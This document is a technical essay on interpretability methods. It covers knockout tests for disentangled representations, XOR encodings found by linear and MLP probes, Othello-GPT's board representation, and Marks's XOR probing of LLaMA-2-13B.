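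Verdinelli and Wasserman propose a decorrelated LOCO, which estimates how important X would be if X and Z were independent. It keeps the relationship between the inputs and the outcome but replaces the joint distribution of X and Z with the product of their separate distributions. Applied to a knockout, this would correctly raise the score of the perfect code with 80% agreement from 0.4 to 1. But it would wrongly do the same for the network with a noisy spare copy of shape, because it removes all dependence between units, including the kind the tester wants to find. A knockout test needs the factors to be independent, but it must leave the units as they are.

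Decorrelated importance is also hard to estimate when X and Z are highly correlated, because some combinations of their values rarely occur and the model has to extrapolate to them. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that when the correlation is perfect, the data don't determine the importance, and any confidence interval for it would be infinitely long. A similar limit applies to each remedy for the knockout test.

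### Balancing the data

The most direct remedy is to test the encoder on data in which every combination of factor values is equally common. From 1,000 pictures in which shape and colour agree 80% of the time, the tester could keep all 200 in which they disagree and a random 200 of the 800 in which they agree. A new predictor without z1 would do no better than chance on the perfect code, and the knockout score would be 1. A network with the noisy copy would still score 0.4, because the copy would be right 80% of the time.

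Balancing can also expose a fault that correlated data hide. A network trained on the original pictures might guess colour partly from shape. It would then make more mistakes on blue squares and red circles, which are as common in the balanced set as the other combinations. Mueller and colleagues get the same benefit by testing on sentences in which the factors are uncorrelated.

Balancing every combination of factors takes a lot of data. Here the tester discards 60% of the pictures, and twenty two-valued factors would have more than a million combinations to fill. Balancing only pairs of factors is not enough, because the XOR collection is already balanced in pairs yet lacks four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and size. The tester would have to draw new pictures for those four, since selecting or reweighting the existing ones cannot supply them.

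### A baseline from the true values

Where balancing is impractical, the tester can work out how well a perfect code would do on the same data. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) builds this baseline into its oracle impurity score. For each pair of concepts, the score compares two predictors of the second concept, one trained on the unit for the first concept and the other on the first concept's true value. Only a difference between their results counts as an impurity. With 80% agreement between colour and shape, a perfect code's colour unit predicts shape as well as the true colour does, so the code gets the ideal score of 0.

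*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to mutual information. It counts the information a unit carries about another concept as leakage only if it exceeds the information that the true concepts share. Its scores were better than those of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues at predicting how models respond when a person corrects a concept. But both baselines compare concepts in pairs, so neither would detect an XOR spread over two units.

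A second measure from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the niche impurity score, is closer to a knockout test. It removes every unit whose correlation with a concept exceeds a threshold, predicts the concept from the rest, and averages the result over many thresholds. It can detect combinations of units, but it has no baseline computed from the true values. With an ideal predictor, the perfect code with 80% agreement would score 0.62, where 0.5 means no impurity.

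For a knockout test, the matching baseline is a predictor of shape that sees the true values of all the other factors. Its accuracy is what the remaining units of a perfect code would achieve. In the 80% example, this limits the knockout score to at most 0.4. If a network scores 0.1, its remaining units contain information about shape that the correlation doesn't explain. In the XOR collection, the maximum is 0, so the score carries no information about the network.

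The true-value baseline can miss some faults. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that the two impurity scores could not distinguish models that used the relevant part of an input from models that relied on other parts. Both scores compare a model's concept predictions with the true labels. To find this fault, the study had to alter the inputs and check which predictions changed.

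### Conditioning on the other factors

Comparing two separate accuracies can also miss a real second source of shape in the network. Suppose that shape and colour agree in 80% of pictures, and that the network ignores colour but has a second, noisy copy of shape that is right 80% of the time. The remaining units and the true colour each predict shape with 80% accuracy, so the comparison finds no excess.

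*Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by giving the baseline information to both predictors. In a knockout test, one predictor would get the true values of the other factors, and the other would get those values together with the remaining units. Any improvement must come from information that the remaining units add. The tester should measure it with log loss, because accuracy doesn't change in this example. Colour and the noisy copy are equally reliable, so the predictor can only guess when they disagree. Its accuracy therefore stays at 80%, but its uncertainty about shape falls from 0.72 bits to 0.54.

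With few factors, the tester can instead run the knockout separately within each group, such as the red pictures, but the correction for chance then needs care. In their preprint, Mahon and colleagues set the chance level at the sum of the squared class frequencies, which is 0.68 when 80% of the red pictures show squares. A predictor that always answers "square" is right 80% of the time and gets an adjusted accuracy of 0.375, though it has learned nothing from the units. Its adjusted accuracy is 0 if the chance level is instead the share of the most common class.

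Almudévar and Ortega's definition of disentanglement requires that, once a factor's value is known, its unit carries no further information about the other factors. They measure disentanglement with two scores. Minimality is the share of a unit's information that concerns its factor, and sufficiency is the share of the information about a factor that its best unit contains. In tests with four artificial factors, only these scores behaved as they should at every level of dependence. For autoencoders trained on the three image datasets, sufficiency remained a good predictor of classifier accuracy as the factors became more dependent, while the older metrics' correlations with accuracy dropped sharply.

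These scores avoid the false alarm, but they can't replace a knockout test because they measure one unit at a time. The clean code and the hidden XOR code from the worked example have identical minimality and sufficiency scores. The plain copy has a higher minimality score than either because two of its three units encode only the factor.

Conditioning fails when the other factors determine the one under test, because the remaining units then can't improve the prediction. It also requires labels for every property that varies with the factor. If the squares in a collection tend to be brightly lit and the lighting isn't labelled, a unit that encodes only brightness will help predict shape even after conditioning on the labelled factors.

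## A board-game model whose piece colours looked nonlinear

The tests so far look in the units for factors that someone has already labelled, such as shape, colour or size. But a network may store a different variable from the labelled one, which can make a simple encoding look complicated. This happened with Othello-GPT, a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

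In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips every line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the player's colour, so a square can change colour many times. Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with eight layers that each output 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves such as "E3". They gave it no information about the board, the rules or the colours of the discs.

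In new games, the network's top prediction is illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

### Probing for colour

To find out whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes on the output of each layer to predict whether a square was black, white or empty. They used a linear probe and a small MLP, and repeated the test on a copy of the network with random weights. The table gives the error rates in percent.

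| Layer | Untrained, linear | Untrained, MLP | Trained, linear | Trained, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 20.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 26.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 23.1 | 4.6 |

On average, about 47% of the squares are empty, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time. A probe that correctly identified the occupied squares but guessed their colour at random would be wrong about 26.5% of the time. On the untrained network, the linear and nonlinear probes both have error rates close to 26.5%. Occupancy is easy to read because a square stays occupied once someone has played there, which makes occupancy a linear function of the moves.

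In the trained network, the linear probe does only a few points better than the coin toss, while the MLP's error rate falls to 1.7%. At layer 7, switching from a linear probe to an MLP lowers the error rate by 20.5 points in the trained network but only 2.5 in the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

### Mine or theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. With the black and white labels, their comparison gives about 75% for a linear probe and 98.7% for a nonlinear one.

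The two sets of labels differ by an XOR. In the table, each value has its bit in brackets.

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | Player to move (0) | Black (0) |
| Black (0) | Opponent (1) | White (1) |
| White (1) | Player to move (0) | White (1) |
| White (1) | Opponent (1) | Black (0) |

The colour bit is 1 exactly when the ownership bit and the bit for whose turn it is differ. This is an XOR, which a weighted sum can't compute, so a linear probe for colour fails across all moves even though the network encodes ownership linearly. If the tester uses only positions where Black is to move, colour and ownership coincide, so a linear probe for colour succeeds.

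Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that one unit in layer 5 responded on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Separate linear probes for odd and even moves were highly accurate, but their weights for telling black from white were nearly the negatives of each other, so the two patterns cancel out in a probe trained on all moves. Nanda suggests that the original MLP probe extracted whose turn it was and who owned the disc, then computed the XOR itself.

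The XOR is not perfectly balanced. Each move adds a disc and flips at least one, so the player who has just moved tends to have slightly more discs, which makes whose turn it is a weak clue to a disc's colour. This may explain some of the linear probe's small advantage over chance.

### Editing the board

A probe can decode information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's activations mid-game, adjusting them step by step from layer 4 onwards until the MLP probe's output changed to a different state for one square. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed.

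The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that could arise in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in 1,000 positions that could not. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

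The edits show that the network's predictions depend on this information, but not whether the network encodes it as colour or ownership. Within one position the player to move is fixed, so turning a black disc white is the same edit as changing its owner. That explains how Li and colleagues could edit the board successfully with a probe for colour. The better argument for ownership is simplicity, because one direction per square works whoever's turn it is.

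Good linear decoding doesn't guarantee that an edit will work. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that one-layer Othello networks encode the board about as well as the first layer of larger ones, yet don't use that encoding to choose moves. A network with four layers and a single attention head did use it.

### XOR depends on the choice of factor

Whether an encoding is XOR-style depends on which variable the experimenter chooses as the factor. Any two of colour, ownership and turn determine the third. If a network stored colour and turn linearly, ownership would be their XOR, and an experimenter who labelled discs "mine" and "theirs" would find a nonlinear encoding.

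The choice of factor also affects whether a knockout test gives the right answer. Suppose a simplified network has only two units, one for ownership and one for turn. If the factor is ownership, this is the clean code from the worked example, and its high knockout score is correct. The same two units form the XOR-only code when the factor is colour, so the high score is then a false pass.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give an example from physics. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a unit equal to the squared distance between two objects. The unit encodes distance nonlinearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula.

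When a linear probe fails, the solution may be to change the label instead of using a more powerful predictor. A tester who suspects that a second variable is involved can split the data by that variable and fit a linear probe to each part. If these probes succeed but a single probe fails on the pooled data, and the weights reverse sign between the parts, the network probably encodes the XOR of the factor and the second variable. The β-VAE's shape encoding is a good candidate for this test, for instance with a separate linear classifier for each size or orientation.

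Relabelling can also make an encoding look linear in a variable that means nothing, since every encoding is linear in some variable. In the hidden XOR code, z2 is a perfect linear encoding of "g XOR r", but r is a meaningless coin toss. "Mine or theirs" is a better label because anyone can define it from the rules of the game, without looking at the network, and edits based on it have the predicted effect.

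*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also uses relative labels ("current", "opponent" and "empty"), and looks for structure that the separate probes for each square share. The result doesn't seem limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

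### Does the predictor find the factor or compute it?

If Nanda is right about the XOR, the MLP computed colour from two simpler variables. A more powerful predictor, given only the list of moves, could learn the rules of Othello and work out the whole board, so its accuracy would be no evidence that the network had done the same. Similarly, the MLP in a knockout test may compute the factor from the remaining units instead of finding it encoded there.

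Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have encoded these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

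| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is almost as good at the meaningless task as at the real one, so we can learn little from its 97.3% accuracy about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units makes the MLP much more selective and barely lowers its accuracy. But a linear probe isn't always enough. In identifying which word another word depends on, an MLP got 92.3% and a bilinear probe (a simpler model that compares two words) got 89.0%. An MLP kept simple by penalising large weights still got 90.5%.

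Control tasks remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, assigns a random label to each position in the chain of reasoning to check whether its probes only detect positions.

#### Accuracy on unseen data

Mahon and colleagues answer the objection by testing the predictor on unseen pictures. This rules out memorising but not computation, as the control task shows. Hewitt and Liang also tested their probes on unseen sentences, and the MLP still got 92.8% because the same words appeared in the training and test sentences. That result showed that ELMo encodes which word it has read, not that it encodes the random labels. Likewise, a predictor that had learned the rules of Othello would succeed on unseen games.

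Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that if the purpose of a probe is to estimate mutual information, there is no difference between learning a task and finding its answer encoded, and the best probe is always the most accurate one. They accept the awkward consequence that a representation never contains more information about a factor than the input does, because processing can't add information. If every sentence has a distinct representation, the representation contains exactly as much information as the sentence, so information alone can't show what the network has contributed.

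#### Comparing with an untrained network

An untrained network is a better check, because it passes on some information about the input without having learned anything. The MLP was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained Othello-GPT and as little as 1.7% of the time on the trained one, so it wasn't working out the board from whatever traces of the moves survive in a random network. The same check is much less favourable for parts of speech, where Hewitt and Liang's MLP was 97.1% accurate when ELMo's context-reading layers were untrained and 97.3% accurate when they were trained.

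However, a probe can pass this check and still do some of the computation itself. Othello-GPT had already done the harder part, tracking flips, but the MLP probe apparently still had to combine ownership with turn. Testing the probe on an untrained network couldn't detect this step because that network had no usable encoding of ownership to combine. Shuffling a trained network's weights gives another baseline, but it has the same limitation if the shuffling destroys the variables that the probe combines.

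Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained baseline predictors without using the network. Their only inputs were which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, ignoring all flips. On colour, the baseline got 80%, while a linear probe of Othello-GPT got only 74%. On ownership, the baseline got 81%, or 80% with a linear predictor, while the linear probe got 99%. The probe is therefore using information that disc placement doesn't supply, which is strong evidence that the network itself computes the flips.

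Garg's MLP probe got 89% on colour, well below the original 98%, but it was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. With so little data, this nonlinear probe did worse than a linear probe trained on the right label instead of colour.

#### What remains of the objection

The objection doesn't affect the narrow conclusion of the knockout test. If a new MLP predicts shape accurately from the remaining units, those units contain information about shape. But this doesn't show that the network has a second encoding of shape, because the MLP might have computed shape from units that describe the object's outline, just as the MLP in the board-game case computed colour from ownership and turn.

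Subtracting one accuracy from the other doesn't remove this problem. The full predictor can read shape directly from the matched unit, while the new one has to compute it from the other units. A more capable MLP may therefore improve only the new predictor's accuracy, which lowers the knockout score and makes the representation look more entangled.

A tester could run the same knockout on an untrained encoder to see how much of the surviving accuracy is due to training. As a control task in dSprites, the tester could also give each of the 240 combinations of size and orientation a random label and train the MLP to predict it from the remaining units. If the MLP succeeds, it can compute arbitrary functions of what those units encode, so its success with shape is weaker evidence that the network encodes shape. Mahon and colleagues report neither check in their main text. Repeating the knockout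 with hidden layers smaller than their 256 units would also help, since two hidden units are enough for a simple XOR.

### A knockout on Othello-GPT

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, ran something close to a knockout test on this network to see whether it had a spare copy of the board. For each square, they trained a linear probe on the output of layer 5, with ownership labels, and got 99.4% accuracy. They then removed the directions the probe used to separate its three classes and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, which they describe as no better than random. They conclude that the board representation is unique.

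The result is good evidence against a second linear copy, but a linear probe would also have failed if the second copy were encoded as an XOR, as in the hidden XOR code. To rule out such a copy, we would need to train an MLP on the remaining activations and run the controls for its power.

The 33% is also surprisingly low. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 47% of the time, so either the score gives the three classes equal weight or the new probe was poorly fitted. Nanda and colleagues report a similar figure, about 35%, for a linear probe on an untrained network, but Li and colleagues' linear probe on an untrained network was right more than 70% of the time. Before treating 33% as proof that nothing remains, a tester should check that the new probe does at least as well as always answering "empty".

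## A language model in which linear probes do find XORs

A weighted sum of two bits can't give their XOR, but some weighted sum of the thousands of units in a language model's layer might. In January 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested this on LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model from Meta, and found that linear probes could identify XORs almost perfectly.

Marks had set out to disprove an idea from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah had suggested that when a language model encodes two factors linearly, it also encodes their XOR linearly, even if the XOR has no obvious use. Shah was talking about one experiment and didn't expect this of every pair of factors, but Marks found the idea implausible even in that experiment.

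The dataset had 1,500 statements that place a city in a country, and 1,500 negated versions containing "not". Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The XOR of speaker and negation is 1 for Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones, and 0 for the other two kinds. Marks chose these two features because their XOR has no natural meaning that would be useful for the model to track.

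At layer 14, the model produces 5,120 numbers for the full stop that ends each statement, by which point it has processed the whole sentence. Marks trained logistic regressions on these numbers for 80% of the statements. On the rest, the probes classified the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly. Memorising can't explain this, because although a linear probe on 5,120 numbers could fit almost any labelling of the 2,400 training statements, a memorised labelling would not carry over to new ones.

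Marks then centred the negated and plain statements separately, subtracting each group's average activations from the activations of every statement in it. No linear probe can detect negation well after that, because both groups have the same average. Linear probes could still identify the XOR of speaker and negation, and also the XOR of negation and truth. Marks got similar results with the names at the end of the statements, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

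### Why a wide layer can carry an XOR

The proof about two bits still holds, but a probe on a whole layer can use more than those two bits. If the network has computed a number that is high only when Alice speaks and the sentence contains "not", the probe has the product of the two bits as an extra input. The XOR is then a weighted sum of the two bits and their product, as in the worked example.

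The extra number doesn't have to be a clean product. Take the average activations for each of the four kinds of statement and compute

d = (Alice, plain − Bob, plain) − (Alice, negated − Bob, negated).

If d is zero, changing the speaker shifts the activations by the same amount whether or not the sentence is negated. The four averages are then the corners of a parallelogram, the two XOR classes have the same average, and logistic regression can do no better than guess. If d isn't zero, the two class averages differ along d, and how well a probe can use that difference depends on the size of d relative to the other variation in the activations. Centring doesn't affect d, because it subtracts the same amount from both averages inside each bracket. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same double difference to look for a direction that combines truth with negation.

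Adding more units doesn't by itself produce such a direction. Lee and Kondor mapped two bits into 64 dimensions with a random affine map, which only takes weighted sums and adds constants. A linear probe for whether the bits matched scored 0.501, no better than chance, while a probe that could also use products scored 1.000. An affine map always turns a parallelogram into a parallelogram or flattens it, so d stays at zero regardless of the number of units. d can be nonzero only if a nonlinear step acts on both factors together.

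Lee and Kondor also tested XORs in two Pythia models, with results that seem to contradict Marks. They used sentences stating whether A, B and C were true, and found that predicting A XOR B required products of two inputs at every layer they tested. Predicting the XOR of all three required products of three. But their predictors received only the scores of linear probes for A, B and C. Those scores behave much like three binary units, so the small-code problem applies here too. The predictors could not detect an XOR direction elsewhere in the layer.

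### Shuffled weights and other checks

To test whether any large network would produce XOR directions by accident, just by passing its inputs through many nonlinear steps, Marks shuffled the values within each of LLaMA's weight matrices and repeated the experiment. Linear probes could still identify the speaker and the negation, because a given word still enters the network as the same numbers every time. But on their XOR, the probe did not beat 75%, the accuracy of a simple "Alice or not" rule. Marks concluded that the original network's near-perfect result depends on something it learned in training.

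Some accuracies in the control were well below 50%, which made other researchers suspicious, because a probe that finds nothing should score about 50%. The cause seems to be how Marks split the data. Suppose ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If eight go into the training set, including all five true ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth will get both wrong.

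The XOR labels have a similar problem. A statement and its negation have the same speaker, so their XOR values are always opposite. A probe that memorised cities would tend to misclassify a test statement if the other statement in its pair was in the training set. This flaw lowers accuracy, so it can't have produced the trained network's near-perfect score. But it may have lowered the shuffled network's score, which makes the control somewhat less convincing.

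Marks reran both networks on 10,000 inputs to check that the scores far below 50% would disappear with more data. Each input consisted of text generated by a LLaMA model, a likely or unlikely next word, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". Marks thought a more thorough test would need factors that don't depend on single words.

A partial replication was less successful. Another researcher added the names to Amazon product reviews and probed a different, unnamed model, using 100,000 training examples. The probes got more than 90% on speaker and on sentiment, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two varied by layer and reached at most 75%. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, a third group found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

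A score of 75% could come from an OR rule or from a weak XOR direction. Either way, the near-perfect accuracy in LLaMA-2-13B doesn't seem to extend to every model and every pair of factors.

### Why a network might encode a useless XOR

Shah's first explanation was that XORs are useful, because a later layer can compute any yes-or-no function of a and b as a weighted sum of a, b and a XOR b. For example, a AND b = (a + b − (a XOR b)) / 2. Negation is a particularly plausible case, because "not" reverses the truth of a statement, and reversing a bit is an XOR. A network might routinely combine "not" with other factors and use only some of the results.

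This explanation works less well for "true" XOR "banana", which has no apparent use. One suggestion was that early layers compute many combinations in advance because they have no information about which ones later layers will use. If so, training that penalises unneeded computation should remove the useless XORs, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

A second possibility is that the XOR is a by-product of other factors. A language model benefits from tracking "first name Michael AND last name Jordan", because the combination identifies a person. Many such factors could each be slightly correlated with the XOR of Alice and "not", and a probe could add up these weak signals. Marks considered this the most likely explanation but was not satisfied with it. Near-perfect accuracy would require either many factors with the right correlations or a few with very little noise.

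The third explanation is interference. Suppose some of the same attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, help carry both the speaker and the negation to the final full stop. A head that is carrying "not" then contributes less to the signal for Alice, so that signal differs slightly between plain and negated statements. This difference is d, and it arises without any computation devoted to the XOR. Interference should produce a small d, which is consistent with Marks's plots. With directions ranked by how much the activations varied along them, negation appeared along the first, the speaker along the third, and the XOR only from about the sixth onwards.

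Interference seems to me the simplest of the three, but they are compatible, and the experiments don't separate them.

#### How many XORs can fit

If a network encoded the XOR of every group of its factors, the number of XORs would double with each new factor. Marks saw this as a serious problem for anyone trying to list what a network encodes. But according to a proof offered in the discussion, linear probes can recover every XOR of N independent factors without error only if the layer has roughly 2^(N/2) dimensions or more. With 5,120 dimensions, they can do this for at most 24 factors.

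Encoding the XORs of pairs takes far fewer dimensions than encoding the XORs of all groups. A hundred factors have 4,950 pairs, so a separate direction for every factor and every pair would fit into 5,120 dimensions. LLaMA could therefore encode many two-way XORs, but it can't encode the XORs of all groups if it has more than a few dozen factors.

### A toy model with readable XORs

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how a layer can make XORs readable without being trained to do so. The toy network has 100 binary inputs, three of which are on at a time, and a layer of 1,000 neurons. Newgas trained it so that a weighted sum of the neurons would give the AND of each pair of inputs. There are 4,950 pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron.

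In the trained network, each neuron gives each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs v1 and v2, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs and class C the negative weight for both. B1 has the positive weight only for v1, and B2 only for v2. A neuron outputs its weighted sum plus a constant, or zero if the total is negative. With a constant of 0.05 and the other inputs ignored, the outputs are:

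| v1 | v2 | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so the right weights can turn them into any function of the two inputs. The AND is 4(A + C − B1 − B2). The other two functions of interest here are

v1 = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

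v1 XOR v2 = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C.

(The appendix swaps B1 and B2 in the formula for v1, so the printed formula gives v2.) A linear probe can thus read XOR from a network trained only on AND. The other inputs add noise, but the probe can average it out over the neurons in each class. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error in reading an AND is proportional to s²/d, where s is the number of inputs that are on and d is now the number of neurons.

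Training isn't essential here, because Newgas found a similar pattern when the first layer kept its random weights. That seems to conflict with Marks's shuffled LLaMA, but Fabien Roger's simulations suggest a reason for the difference. Roger passed random vectors of +1s and −1s through ten untrained networks with skip connections, and XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each factor. A random layer can therefore make an XOR readable, but only if the two factors are prominent enough in its input. They are prominent in Newgas's network, where at most one other input is on when v1 and v2 both are. LLaMA's activations vary with the city, the country and everything else about the sentence, which could hide a weak XOR.

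### Should XORs make probes generalise badly?

Marks thought XOR directions should make linear probes generalize badly. Suppose we train a probe for truth using only Bob's statements. In that data, "true" and "true XOR Alice" always have the same value, so training doesn't favor either one and the probe will use both. For Alice's statements, the two have opposite values. If both directions are equally strong, their contributions cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. The same should happen with any factor that stays constant in training and changes later, even one unrelated to truth.

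Linear probes often work reasonably well on new kinds of data. Marks's own probe for truth, trained on Alice's statements, worked fine on Bob's.

Shah replied that basic factors such as truth and speaker probably produce more variation in the activations than their XORs do. To see why this helps, suppose truth shifts the activations by +1 or −1 along one direction, and the XOR shifts them by +s or −s along another. With equal noise in all directions, a probe trained on Bob's statements gives the two directions weights in the ratio 1 to s. The size of its score is then

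1 + s² for Bob's statements, and 1 − s² for Alice's,

where a negative value means that the probe gets the answer backwards. If s is 1, the score for Alice's statements is zero, as in Marks's argument. If s is one half, it is 0.75 instead of 1.25. The probe is less confident, but without noise it still gets every statement right.

Newgas reaches a similar conclusion from the size of the weights. In the formulas above, the squared weights add up to about 267 for the XOR but only 46 for v1. Testers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so a probe that could use either will tend to use v1.

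Marks agreed that weaker XORs would reduce the problem but did not accept that they would remove it, and asked why basic factors should be stronger. Shah answered that training devotes more of a network's resources to what is useful. They also disagreed about whether the problem is new. Shah saw it as an ordinary misleading correlation, because a factor and its XOR agree throughout the training data. Marks replied that a tester can balance a dataset for a few known factors, but not for every possible combination of them.

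#### Truth and negation

Some XORs are represented strongly enough for linear probes to find them. For example, the truth of "Lyon is not in France" is the XOR of whether Lyon is in France and whether the sentence contains "not". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three orthogonal directions in Llama-2, one each for the truth of the statement, the truth of its un-negated version, and whether it is negated. Any two of these values determine the third by XOR, and all three have a natural meaning.

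Marks's truth probes, when trained on plain statements, did not transfer well to negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes two directions that account for such failures. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other also separates them, but the two sides swap when the statements are negated, so it represents the XOR of truth and negation.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions throughout Llama-3.1-8B, using the same kind of statements about cities. At layer 7, the XOR direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 12, the two directions each explained about 33% of the variance. By the middle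 layers, the general direction dominated and the probes generalised well.

The simple formula predicts this pattern. In layer 7, s² is about 3.8, so 1 − s² is well below zero and the probe's answers should reverse. Marks's worry is therefore justified where an XOR is stronger than the factor, and Shah's reply holds where the XOR is weaker. Both cases can occur within a few layers of the same model.

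### How much of the layer the probe explains

A probe's success doesn't show how strong its direction is. For this reason, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that probe accuracy alone is weak evidence of one. They prove that with enough random nonlinear units, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input. In a simulation with two factors, an untrained network with about 100 units was enough for a probe to recover both factors almost perfectly. They didn't test XORs, but XOR can be written as z1 + z2 − 2·z1·z2, which is smooth, so the argument covers it too.

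They propose three further tests:

- Reverse predictivity runs the prediction the other way. It measures how much of the variance in the whole representation a linear function of the factors can explain.
- Spectral concentration measures how far the representation's strongest directions, those with the most variance, are linear functions of the factors.
- The third test trains a probe under one condition and applies it under another.

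Reverse predictivity can be tiny even when a probe is perfect. Suppose 12 of a layer's 768 units each store one factor exactly, and the other 756 vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A linear probe recovers every factor, but the factors explain only 12/768, or 1.6%, of the layer's variance.

Kutluozen and colleagues applied the tests to DINOv3-B/16, a vision model, using computer-drawn scenes in two visual styles. The factors were 12 coordinates of people and animals. The table compares the trained model with one that has the same architecture but random weights.

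| Test | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the factors that a linear probe explains | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Variance of the representation that the factors explain | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| The same for the 32 strongest directions, weighted equally | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation of probe output with the true value, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true value, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

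The first three rows use the model's summary of the picture, and the last two use an average over the picture's patches. The random network scored 0.33 partly because the penalty on the probe's weights was fixed; with a better-chosen penalty, it reached 0.66. Random units don't match trained ones at this width, which fits Marks's control.

The 0.18 should also be compared with the maximum possible value. Twelve factors can span at most 12 directions, so they can't explain more variance than the 12 strongest directions contain. In one of the two styles, the factors reached 35% of that limit, compared with 5% for random weights. Larger versions of DINOv3 were easier to probe, but the factors explained less of their variance.

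Penalizing large weights during training also affects the result. In the simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 units to report the two factors. The factors explained 99% of the variance in its units with a strong penalty and 78% without one, although probe accuracy was perfect both times. Using a weak direction takes large weights, so the penalty makes the network less likely to use one, much as it makes a probe less likely to use Newgas's XOR.

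These tests have limits too. On dSprites and MPI3D, the trained model was easier to probe than the random one but had lower reverse predictivity, and some comparisons changed sign depending on how the factors were coded. A low score also doesn't mean the network ignores a factor, because a weak direction can still affect its output. Nobody has reported running the three tests on Marks's XORs in LLaMA. The XORs appear late in Marks's plots, which suggests their reverse predictivity would be low.

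### Linear predictors after a knockout

In the three-unit codes, logistic regression succeeded on a plain copy of the factor and failed on a hidden XOR. In a wide layer, it may succeed on both, because the remaining units may include a direction for the XOR. If a linear predictor still works after a knockout, the factor is still linearly readable, but this doesn't show that the network has a simple second copy.

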